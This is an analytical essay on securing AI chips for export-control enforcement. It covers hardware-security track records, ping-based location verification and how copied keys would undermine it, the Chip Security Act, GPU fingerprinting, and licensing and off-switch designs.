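Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite several cases of individual researchers with low budgets defeating the protections of leading companies. One hardware-security expert told them that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. The IBM 4758 is only a partial exception, because the Cambridge group never got through its shell but did extract keys through its commands.

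The interviews also gave reasons to expect AI chips to do worse than dedicated security hardware. One expert said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies that security might require giving up some performance. Academics said companies rarely hire leading security laboratories to attack their products. Several experts favoured putting security functions in a separate, simpler part of the chip, which Baker and colleagues say leading AI chips lack. That criticism may not fully apply to Nvidia's H100, if Gu and colleagues are right that only a small security processor can use the chip's identity key.

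The more optimistic writers point to Apple. In January 2024, CNAS cited the iPhone as an example of on-chip mechanisms already working at scale, and estimated that leading firms could harden AI chips adequately in 18 months to four years. Its December paper called Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of the chip that protects an iPhone's most sensitive keys, "highly reliable". Baker and colleagues accept the iPhone as evidence that some track records have improved.

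The June 2026 break weakens this example but doesn't invalidate it. Nearly eight years is a long time for a product that many people want to unlock. The attack gave its finders control of the main start-up program, which is different from extracting a key from the Secure Enclave. The 2019 attack didn't get past the Enclave's protections, according to Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*. A mechanism that relies on a secret key might therefore survive a flaw that defeats one that relies on start-up checks.

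The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. CNAS also says the H100's current protections can't withstand an attacker with physical access, and Baker and colleagues think existing mechanisms may be secure enough. They disagree mostly about how much Apple's success would carry over.

The iPhone's security would probably not carry over very well to AI chips, mainly because the owners have different interests. Most iPhone owners want their phone to be secure, install Apple's updates and would be alarmed to find that someone had opened it. The owner of a restricted AI chip may not want it secured or updated, and may not mind it being opened. A large owner could also spread the cost of an attack over many chips. If an attack cost $2 million, the top price Zerodium offered for an iPhone attack, the owner of 10,000 chips would pay $200 a chip for the first break. iPhone-grade security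 could therefore make an attack too expensive for individuals but still cheap for a data centre, unless each further chip took a lot of work.

Consoles are closer to AI chips in one respect, because the maker treats the owner as an opponent, but the attackers are mostly hobbyists. Bank security modules have the best physical protection in the record, but they are small and slow next to an AI chip and usually belong to someone who wants the keys kept safe. Server processors are the closest match overall, and their record is among the worst. But Intel and AMD never promised to stop physical attacks, so the server cases show what happens when nobody pays for that protection, and don't show how well a serious attempt would work.

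### Whether AI is shortening the times

No study appears to have measured whether AI is speeding up attacks on hardware. *Tamper Resistance* gives an early example of machine learning helping an attacker. Fatemeh Ganji, Shahin Tajik and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed that machine learning could model circuits designed to identify a chip by its physical irregularities. The task was narrow, and the work predates today's AI agents.

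In RAND's data, the median working attack took only 22 days to build once someone had found the flaw, as Federal Times reported. Using AI to build attacks faster would therefore barely shorten the times in this record, which are measured in years, but using it to find flaws faster could shorten them a great deal. Several of the flaws in the table were in start-up code or cryptographic libraries, which an AI system could search if it had a copy. Preparing a chip for a microscope or measuring its radiation still takes a laboratory, although AI could help interpret the measurements.

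The dates alone are weak evidence that attacks have become faster. Four of the twelve devices in the calculation were still unbroken at the start of 2026, and attackers broke two of those four during the year. Faster attacks would produce this pattern, but so could chance. The Xbox One attack reportedly succeeded because of custom instruments and an enormous number of automated restarts. Devices launched since 2025 would give a better test, but they have been on sale for less than two years, so even a large change might not be visible yet.

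Baker and colleagues expect capable AI agents to help with verification as well. A chipmaker could use them to look for flaws before a design goes into production, though this wouldn't help chips already in use.

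## 2023 to 2026: location verification and what a copied key would do to it

Location verification is probably the on-chip mechanism closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, because of chip smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain, because researchers have to extrapolate from the little over ten smuggling schemes that court cases and journalists have uncovered.

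Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

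### What a ping can prove

In ping-based verification, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. It multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

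Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds to reach the chip, so the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark.

Part of the 20 milliseconds went on producing the signature, so a verifier can tighten the limit if it knows the shortest time that signing could take. If *t* is the round-trip time, *p* the shortest signing time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* satisfies

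*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Allowing 2 milliseconds for signing lowers the limit from 2,000 km to 1,800 km. But if the owner finds a way to sign in half a millisecond, the chip could be 1,950 km away.

The usefulness of such a limit depends on how far the landmark is from the country being ruled out. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 20-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore barely rules out China, while a 15-millisecond reply does so comfortably. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

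Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because cables take detours and traffic queues at routers. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can also add delay on purpose but can't remove the travel time. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems*, a 2026 paper on checking where the computers in a network are, relies on the same fact, that a machine can pretend to be farther from a verifier but never closer. Only a fast reply is therefore strong evidence of where a chip is. Landmarks have to be close to where honest customers keep their chips, or those chips will fail the test.

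Assuming that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds gives a tighter limit on a chip's distance, but the limit can be wrong. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that an owner could cheat by using dark fibre, which is cable free of other people's traffic. If a verifier assumes that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond, it would take a 20-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,000 km, when a chip on dark fibre could be almost twice as far away. Even 200 km per millisecond isn't an absolute limit, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.

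### When another machine can sign

The calculation gives the distance to whatever machine produced the signature. If only the chip can sign, that is the distance to the chip.

Suppose a reseller buys a GPU for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and ships it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The reseller leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each random number to Shenzhen and sends the GPU's signature back to the landmark. The detour adds 5,000 km to the round trip, and light in fibre takes 25 milliseconds to cover that distance. The reply therefore arrives late, and the landmark reports the GPU as possibly missing.

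If the reseller has a copy of the GPU's key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign replies itself, without involving the GPU in Shenzhen. It replies in 2 milliseconds, and the landmark correctly calculates that the signer is within 200 km. More landmarks or more accurate clocks wouldn't help, because they would still be measuring the distance to the computer in Kuala Lumpur.

The reseller needs a working GPU in Shenzhen as well as its key in Kuala Lumpur, so he can't use an extraction method that destroys the chip. Many of the earlier extractions didn't have this constraint. The most worrying precedents for location verification are therefore the attacks that left the device running, such as TEE.fail and the timing attacks on Trusted Platform Modules. A chip that reliably stopped working when someone opened it would be well protected against location fraud, even if a laboratory could still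 read its key.

### From a 2024 paper to Nvidia's own tool

Location verification began as one item in broader proposals for governing AI hardware. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker each suggested a central registry of AI chips, and CNAS discussed location checks in *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. IAPS published its more detailed study that April. It compared three ways for a chip to show where it is:

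| Method | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | about 3 to 100 m | an owner can fake the signals for about $200, and they may not reach a chip indoors |
| Cell towers and wifi | about 50 to 500 m | insecure public networks, and the chip would need an antenna |
| Timed replies | about 10 to 1,000 km | coarse, and needs a network of landmarks |

IAPS preferred timing, the least precise method, because it was the hardest to fake. To enforce export controls, a regulator mostly needs to know that a chip isn't in a restricted country, and timing is often precise enough for that. IAPS illustrated this with real ping data for Japan and China. It thought that existing chips probably needed only new software, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips.

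The 2024 paper also acknowledged that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the method. It predicted that verification combined with a registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state attackers. A regulator would have to know about sales to keep such a registry up to date. CNAS (2025) suggested that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, require notification when controlled chips are exported or change owners.

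BIS had already shown some interest in location verification. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes a rule under which certain foreign data centres could get blanket approval if they could verify that chips hadn't left the destination country. The rule listed timed replies as one possible method.

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judged each method on whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate it is, how secure it is against cheating, and whether it can be repeated. Only pings and physical inspections passed. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and GPS all failed on security.

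The researchers compared the two that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them, Feldgoise told Tavenner. But an owner with copied keys would reverse that result, because pings would find nothing and an inspector would still see an empty rack. CSET recommends both, with pings as the routine check and inspections to follow up leads.

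CSET was less enthusiastic than IAPS had been. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and said the method's significant shortcomings had received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives two of them, taken from another outlet's account of CSET's work. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish nearby data centres, and they can't show who is using a chip. Twenty miles (32 km) adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round-trip time, so a very small unexplained delay can spoil the measurement.

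Nvidia, meanwhile, announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to let customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. The company confirmed at the time that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool estimates location from communication delays and data the servers report about themselves.

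On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-compliance programmes and would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and quotes Nvidia's aim of helping to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Voltgrid News reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia hadn't said when the requirement would begin, which chips it would apply to or what would happen to a company that refused.

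CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after the chip has changed hands several times, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence instead comes from the company that sells the chips. The operators who bought the chips receive the location data, and BIS sees it through audits.

Fleet Intelligence also relies on attestation, which Nvidia reportedly supports for this purpose only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. That would leave out the H100, even though every H100 has its own identity key. Nvidia's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks also applies to the tool. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said the tool would help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

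### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require location checks. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version covered the high-performance chips already subject to export controls, required them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

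Despite its name, a chip security mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July 2025, lists the options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still has secure control of all its chips;
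- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

The first two depend on the honesty of auditors and companies, not on any key in the chip, so a copied key would not affect them.

An August 2025 version, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required chips to permit location verification before they could be exported, starting within a year of the bill becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, which is that within a year, exported chips would have to include a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

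Under that last condition, if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the first mechanisms would have to work with the keys and defences that chips had then. The clause gives Commerce no obvious way to demand better tamper resistance than Nvidia has already built.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, also argues that a year is a long time to wait when AI is advancing quickly, and that the original bill had shorter deadlines. She objects to the word "periodic" as well, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors have long understood. The quoted text would not prevent Commerce from requiring this.

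The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the technical details with him (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

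Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection isn't neutral. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to believe that basic location checks are infeasible. A better objection is that the checks are untested. Measuring the delay from an honest customer's GPU is easy, but it doesn't show how well the system would work against an owner who had a copy of the key.

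Other opponents worry that the feature would harm honest customers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could make American chips, and the systems that run on them, less secure. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' fact sheet, cites a clause that says the bill doesn't require anything that would hinder a chip's functions, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

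The clause addresses concerns about deliberate backdoors but not about mistakes. Extra code weakened both the bank security modules and the Xbox 360. The risk seems manageable for a program that only signs a random number, which is about as small as such an addition can be, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data about the servers.

A third objection is that location is the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by someone with ties to China. A ping would return the same result in both cases.

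Location verification can address smuggled chips, but not chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling, but any servers that stayed where it had declared them would pass every location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Closing the smuggling route might still be worthwhile. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

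The bill's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. *Tech* (2026), a news item posted on Senator Jim Banks's website in July, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act. American Compass and two other conservative groups sent a letter urging House leaders to put stronger chip controls in the final text.

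On 3 December 2026, the day of Jensen Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported the chip bills for the first time. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The two chambers were still negotiating, so the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law.

### Silence, copies and empty racks

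Under the bill, a smuggler might not need to copy a key. The bill doesn't require a kill switch, so a smuggled GPU kept off the internet would go on working without ever answering a ping.

A chip that stops responding still gives investigators a lead. The registry would show, for example, that 500 GPUs sold to a buyer in Malaysia had stopped responding, and BIS could ask to see them. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the method would help a small enforcement agency decide where to send its investigators. There would be false alarms, since chips also stop responding when they break down, sit in warehouses or are being shipped. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* accordingly treats each method as one component of a wider system.

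Copied keys become valuable when the buyer wants to avoid that visit. The record is somewhat reassuring here, because each GPU has its own key. An owner who diverts 500 GPUs needs 500 extractions, so in the earlier formula for cost per chip, *F*/*N* + *m*, *m* doesn't shrink as *N* grows. The owner can't use one stolen key for two GPUs, because the registry requires a separate response for each serial number.

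Duplicate replies could also expose a copied key. If a GPU in Shenzhen contacted Nvidia's attestation service while a device with a copy of its key was answering pings in Kuala Lumpur, the same identity would appear in two places. But this would catch only careless smugglers, since a GPU that stays offline produces no duplicates.

Inspections are harder to evade. A copied key can sign a message but can't fill a rack. An inspector doesn't have to count every chip either. If a fraction *f* of the chips at a large site is missing and the inspector looks for *k* of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

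1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 10% of the chips are missing, a random check of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one gone. If 1% are missing, the chance falls to 18%, so an inspection would usually miss a smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many sites. That smuggler would have to extract keys in many places and trust many accomplices, though. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has similarly found that people need to visit the machines.

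Whether this is enough depends on who is cheating. CSET argues that location verification is worth having because it generates leads and makes smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter, and that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings because preventing every case is impossible.

The opposing view is that a state could pay to have the keys copied. At the earlier example's invented figure of $2,000 per chip, copying the keys of 450,000 chips would cost $900 million, plus $5 million for the first break. The chips themselves, at $30,000 each, are worth $13.5 billion, so the keys would add about 7% to the bill. That would not deter a government that badly wanted the chips. Time might be a bigger obstacle. If each team could copy ten keys a day, a hundred teams would need 450 days.

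The leads argument seems stronger for today's smuggling, which mostly passes through resellers and small cloud companies in countries that cooperate with the United States to some degree. These companies would need to obtain an extraction method, use it without ruining the chips, and then keep inspectors out. A state's money helps with the first two, but it wouldn't help a company in Malaysia show inspectors GPUs that are no longer there.

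The argument is much weaker where the chip's owner is a state or is protected by one. A government that has promised to keep its chips at declared sites can refuse a surprise visit, which could leave inspectors unable to follow up a lead. Verification would then have to rely mainly on pings, which would be reliable only if the keys were secure.

All of this assumes that attackers must extract keys from chips one at a time. If someone had kept or stolen the factory copies of the H100 keys, which Nvidia says it destroys, compromising each additional chip would cost almost nothing.

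### Identifying a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel propose verifying location without keys in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between GPUs of the same model, and software can measure some of them. A verifier would record each chip's fingerprint before sale and ask for it again during a ping.

The method makes the many small processing units inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies between GPUs but stays fairly consistent on the same GPU, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a number, called a seed, that changes how the units race and so produces a different fingerprint. The verifier uses each seed only once, because otherwise an owner could record the fingerprint and replay it from anywhere, much like using a copied key.

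Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of the ten runs as the reference and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match of two runs.

The result is promising, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run method's accuracy extends down to 98.5%. At that rate, a check of 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 errors, and the true number could be higher because a larger group is likely to contain closer matches. The test also measured only how well the method could tell the 24 GPUs apart when nobody was trying to deceive it. Tee and Happel say further work is needed to establish whether the fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages,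 heats up or is moved.

Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, 145 times as long as a 20-millisecond round trip. An owner who could make the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of extra distance. Ordinary variation of 1% in the run time would make the distance estimate uncertain by the same amount. Tee and Happel require the run time to be consistent and impossible for an owner to shorten, but they don't report how much it varied. A verifier could perhaps use pings for distance and fingerprints for identity, but it would then also need to show that the same machine had answered both.

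Fingerprints would also take time to collect. A chip that answers one challenge a day for five years needs about 1,800 seeds. At eight reference runs per seed, as in the test, the maker would have to measure each GPU for almost 12 hours before selling it. Weekly challenges would cut this to less than two hours. The maker or regulator would also have to protect the database of correct answers from theft. *Tamper Resistance* pointed out this weakness in earlier schemes of this kind.

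The scheme is secure only if nobody can simulate a particular GPU quickly enough to fake its answers. Tee and Happel don't claim to have shown this, and they expect that doing so would take several rounds of hostile testing. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones couldn't be sure what the next challenge would be. But a verifier can use a reserve program only on chips it has already measured with that program, so it would have to write the programs before the chips left the factory or send inspectors to measure them again.

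## 2024 to 2026: operating licences and remote off switches

A location check can show that a smuggled GPU has gone missing, but the GPU keeps working. The aim of offline licensing is to make it stop. In a version based on random numbers, the exchange runs like this:

1. When the chip starts up, or has nearly used its allowance, it generates a fresh random number. The owner sends the number to the licensor, probably a regulator.
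2. If the licensor is willing to let the owner continue, it signs a licence that contains the random number and permits a set amount of use.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The chip checks the signature with the licensor's public key and confirms that the random number is its own.
4. The chip adds the permitted amount to its allowance and counts down as it works. At zero, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

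The chip never has to connect to the internet, because the owner can email the request and carry the reply to the chip on a memory stick. DirecTV's disabling signal had to reach the pirates' cards, but a GPU in a shielded room with no network would stop without any signal, because no new licence would arrive.

Since the chip holds only the licensor's public key, an owner would have to get the chip to run without a valid licence or obtain the private key to cheat. The closest precedents are therefore the console bypasses and the thefts of keys from companies such as Gemalto. The key extractions from TPMs and YubiKeys are much less relevant.

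### From RAND's design to a firmware update

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed licences for AI chips in 2024. The design, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, combines a licence, a meter that measures use, and a way to throttle the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moving to and from memory. Throttling could shut the chip down completely or restrict a single function.

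Intel already sells licences that unlock certain chip functions, under the name Intel On Demand. A customer who bypassed one of these licences would gain only those functions, whereas a smuggler who bypassed a governance licence would gain a whole working GPU.

In January 2024 CNAS proposed a separate security module that would block an AI chip unless it had a current licence and up-to-date firmware. The firmware requirement would make security updates compulsory, whereas owners of server processors can put off installing them. CNAS suggested starting with simple firmware on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, then adding physical protection in later generations. It also recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips.

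In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. His example licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Each licence specifies one chip and has a number that must be higher than that of the last licence the chip used.

The chip has to store the last number where its owner can't change it. Petrie suggested using spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence uses up one fuse and a chip has 100 to spare, the licences must last 18 days on average to cover five years. A chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, so a GPU that restarted every week would run out of fuses in less than two years. Petrie offered the random-number version as an alternative for chips without suitable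 memory, since it doesn't require them to keep track of old licences.

Based on Nvidia's documentation, he thought the H100 already had the necessary security features. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the work was probably simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another. However, the limiter is a discouraging precedent for security, because miners got past it within three weeks using one of Nvidia's own drivers.

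Petrie recognised a similar danger. If an approved firmware version has a flaw, a chip that has never moved past that version can keep running it indefinitely. A counter in the chip can block older versions, but only after the owner installs a newer one and advances the counter. Owners of GPUs already sold would also have to install the licensing firmware first. Petrie suggested making this a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but a smuggler probably has no warranty.

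A regulator would want an attestation that the owner had installed the update. It might also want attestations that the chip had used its earlier licences, because an owner could otherwise stockpile them. Both kinds of attestation would rely on the chip's device key, so the firmware design still depends partly on a secret in the chip. An owner who copied the key could forge them.

Petrie acknowledged that the firmware version was vulnerable to physical attack, but thought such attacks might be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar firmware that could also disable a chip outside its authorised area. It describes these measures as "not intended to achieve perfect security" and presents them only as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

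### Thousands of small checks

If a chip has a single licence check, one well-timed fault may be enough to skip it. Petrie's next proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), addresses that weakness with thousands of small security blocks built into the silicon, each with its own random number generator, allowance and licence check. Each block would also do a small job the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and would stop doing it when its allowance ran out.

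The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for ECDSA, the signature scheme Sony used, needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, or roughly 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Each block's random number would be 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day, the licensor would issue 3.65 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁶, so an owner couldn't expect to reuse an old licence. The paper puts the number of licences ten times too high, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

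The more blocks a chip has, the harder it is to disable them all without ruining the chip. Suppose an attacker has a hypothetical 99.9% chance of safely disabling each block. The chance of safely disabling all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, on a chip with 1,000 blocks, and 0.005% on a chip with 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. But 10,000 copies of a circuit would also contain 10,000 copies of any mistake in its design, much as every product with Infineon's library inherited the same flaw. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip:

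- One replaces the random number with a counter in permanent memory. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits.
- Another gives each block a secret key that the licensor also holds, because quantum computers might one day be able to forge ECDSA signatures.
- A third uses no cryptography. The block and the licensor share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must quote 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, the owner might have seen half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations, about 34 million, at one a second would take roughly a year.

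The second and third designs put secrets back into the chip, so extraction would matter again. Giving every block different secrets would stop an attacker from using one block's secrets to unlock others. But the licensor would have to store a copy of each secret in a database, which would be an obvious target for thieves.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed on-chip metering, including the security blocks, among the mechanisms that still lacked working prototypes. The blocks would offer redundancy, but they would be scattered across the chip with no protective boundary around them. The paper compared them with two alternatives. The first is a single guard processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would control everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but it would again be a single point of failure, and nobody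 has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. The second would adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have. This would be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Nobody has tested whether the blocks would stop a skilled attacker. Designers would have to make sure no useful part of the chip could work without them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that the transistors in advanced chips are too small for the most common circuit-editing machines. That may be true today, but the tools have improved before, and an attacker might find a method that doesn't involve editing circuits.

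The blocks would also complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop a GPU that had a valid licence. Operators of secure data centres might object to the requests. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kilobytes of random numbers at each renewal, so a site with 100,000 chips would send 1.6 gigabytes. Security staff would have trouble confirming that those numbers contained no stolen data, since encrypted data looks random too.

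### What happens when the check fails

Bypassing a licence check is worth more to a smuggler than faking a location report. A smuggler who fakes a location report already has a working GPU and is paying only to avoid an investigation. Under a licensing scheme, a smuggled GPU is nearly worthless until somebody bypasses the licence check, so the smuggler might pay almost the full value of the GPU, perhaps $30,000, to unlock it. A licence check therefore has to be much more expensive to bypass on each chip than a location check does.

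The two failures also leave different evidence. Faking a location report puts a false entry in the registry. An owner who has bypassed a licence check no longer needs licences, and the licensor might notice if he stopped requesting them. But he could hide the bypass by continuing to request them.

A bypass does less damage if it has to be repeated on every device, as with the 2011 hardware attack on the Xbox 360, than if it spreads as a download, as the mining-limiter bypasses did. A software bypass of the firmware design could unlock every GPU that still accepted the flawed version. The licensor couldn't easily lock those GPUs again, because its main power is to withhold licences, which they would no longer need. Security blocks in the silicon would offer fewer openings for a purely software attack, but the maker couldn't fix a mistake in them after sale.

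Even if nobody breaks the licence check, the licensor has to know whom to refuse. A reseller who has shipped 500 GPUs to China could keep applying for their licences and pass them on. Petrie suggests random inspections, after which the licensor would stop renewing the licences of any missing chips. Licensing therefore supplements location checks and inspections by limiting how long missing GPUs can run. Without it, they could run for years, but with week-long licences they would stop within about a week of being found missing, unless the owner had stockpiled licences.

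To cut off only the missing GPUs, the licensor must also be able to tell them from the others. Petrie's firmware licences each specify a particular chip. The main version of the security blocks sends only random numbers, which don't prove which chip produced them. With these blocks, the licensor could limit how many chips a customer ran but would have trouble refusing a particular chip. It would help if each block also checked a permanent chip number.

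### The dispute over kill switches

Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted two kinds of rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025). One kind would track chips, and the other would prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. Reuters described the second kind as technically harder. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, concentrated on location.

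On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August it published a statement opposing backdoors and kill switches, in which it argued that either would create a single point of failure and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

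The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Clipper gave the government a way to read people's messages, whereas a licensing chip only needs to send a random number or its identity number. But the objection about a single point of failure applies, because a licensor's key could affect every chip that accepts it.

China's reaction also suggests that licensed chips may be hard to sell. Petrie hoped that licensing would let makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and CNAS suggested offering chip companies better access to export markets in return for stronger security features. But those customers would have to accept that a foreign government could stop their data centres within days by declining to sign new licences. Some would probably prefer a slower chip without that risk.

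The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* does not require an off switch, but its clause about kill switches does not forbid one. The draft would also have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale. That estimate would be useful to anyone designing a licensing scheme.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would delay any requirement for stronger mechanisms. According to Rehman, Commerce would have two years to assess them and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce might not require them until December 2030, and it could decide not to require them at all.

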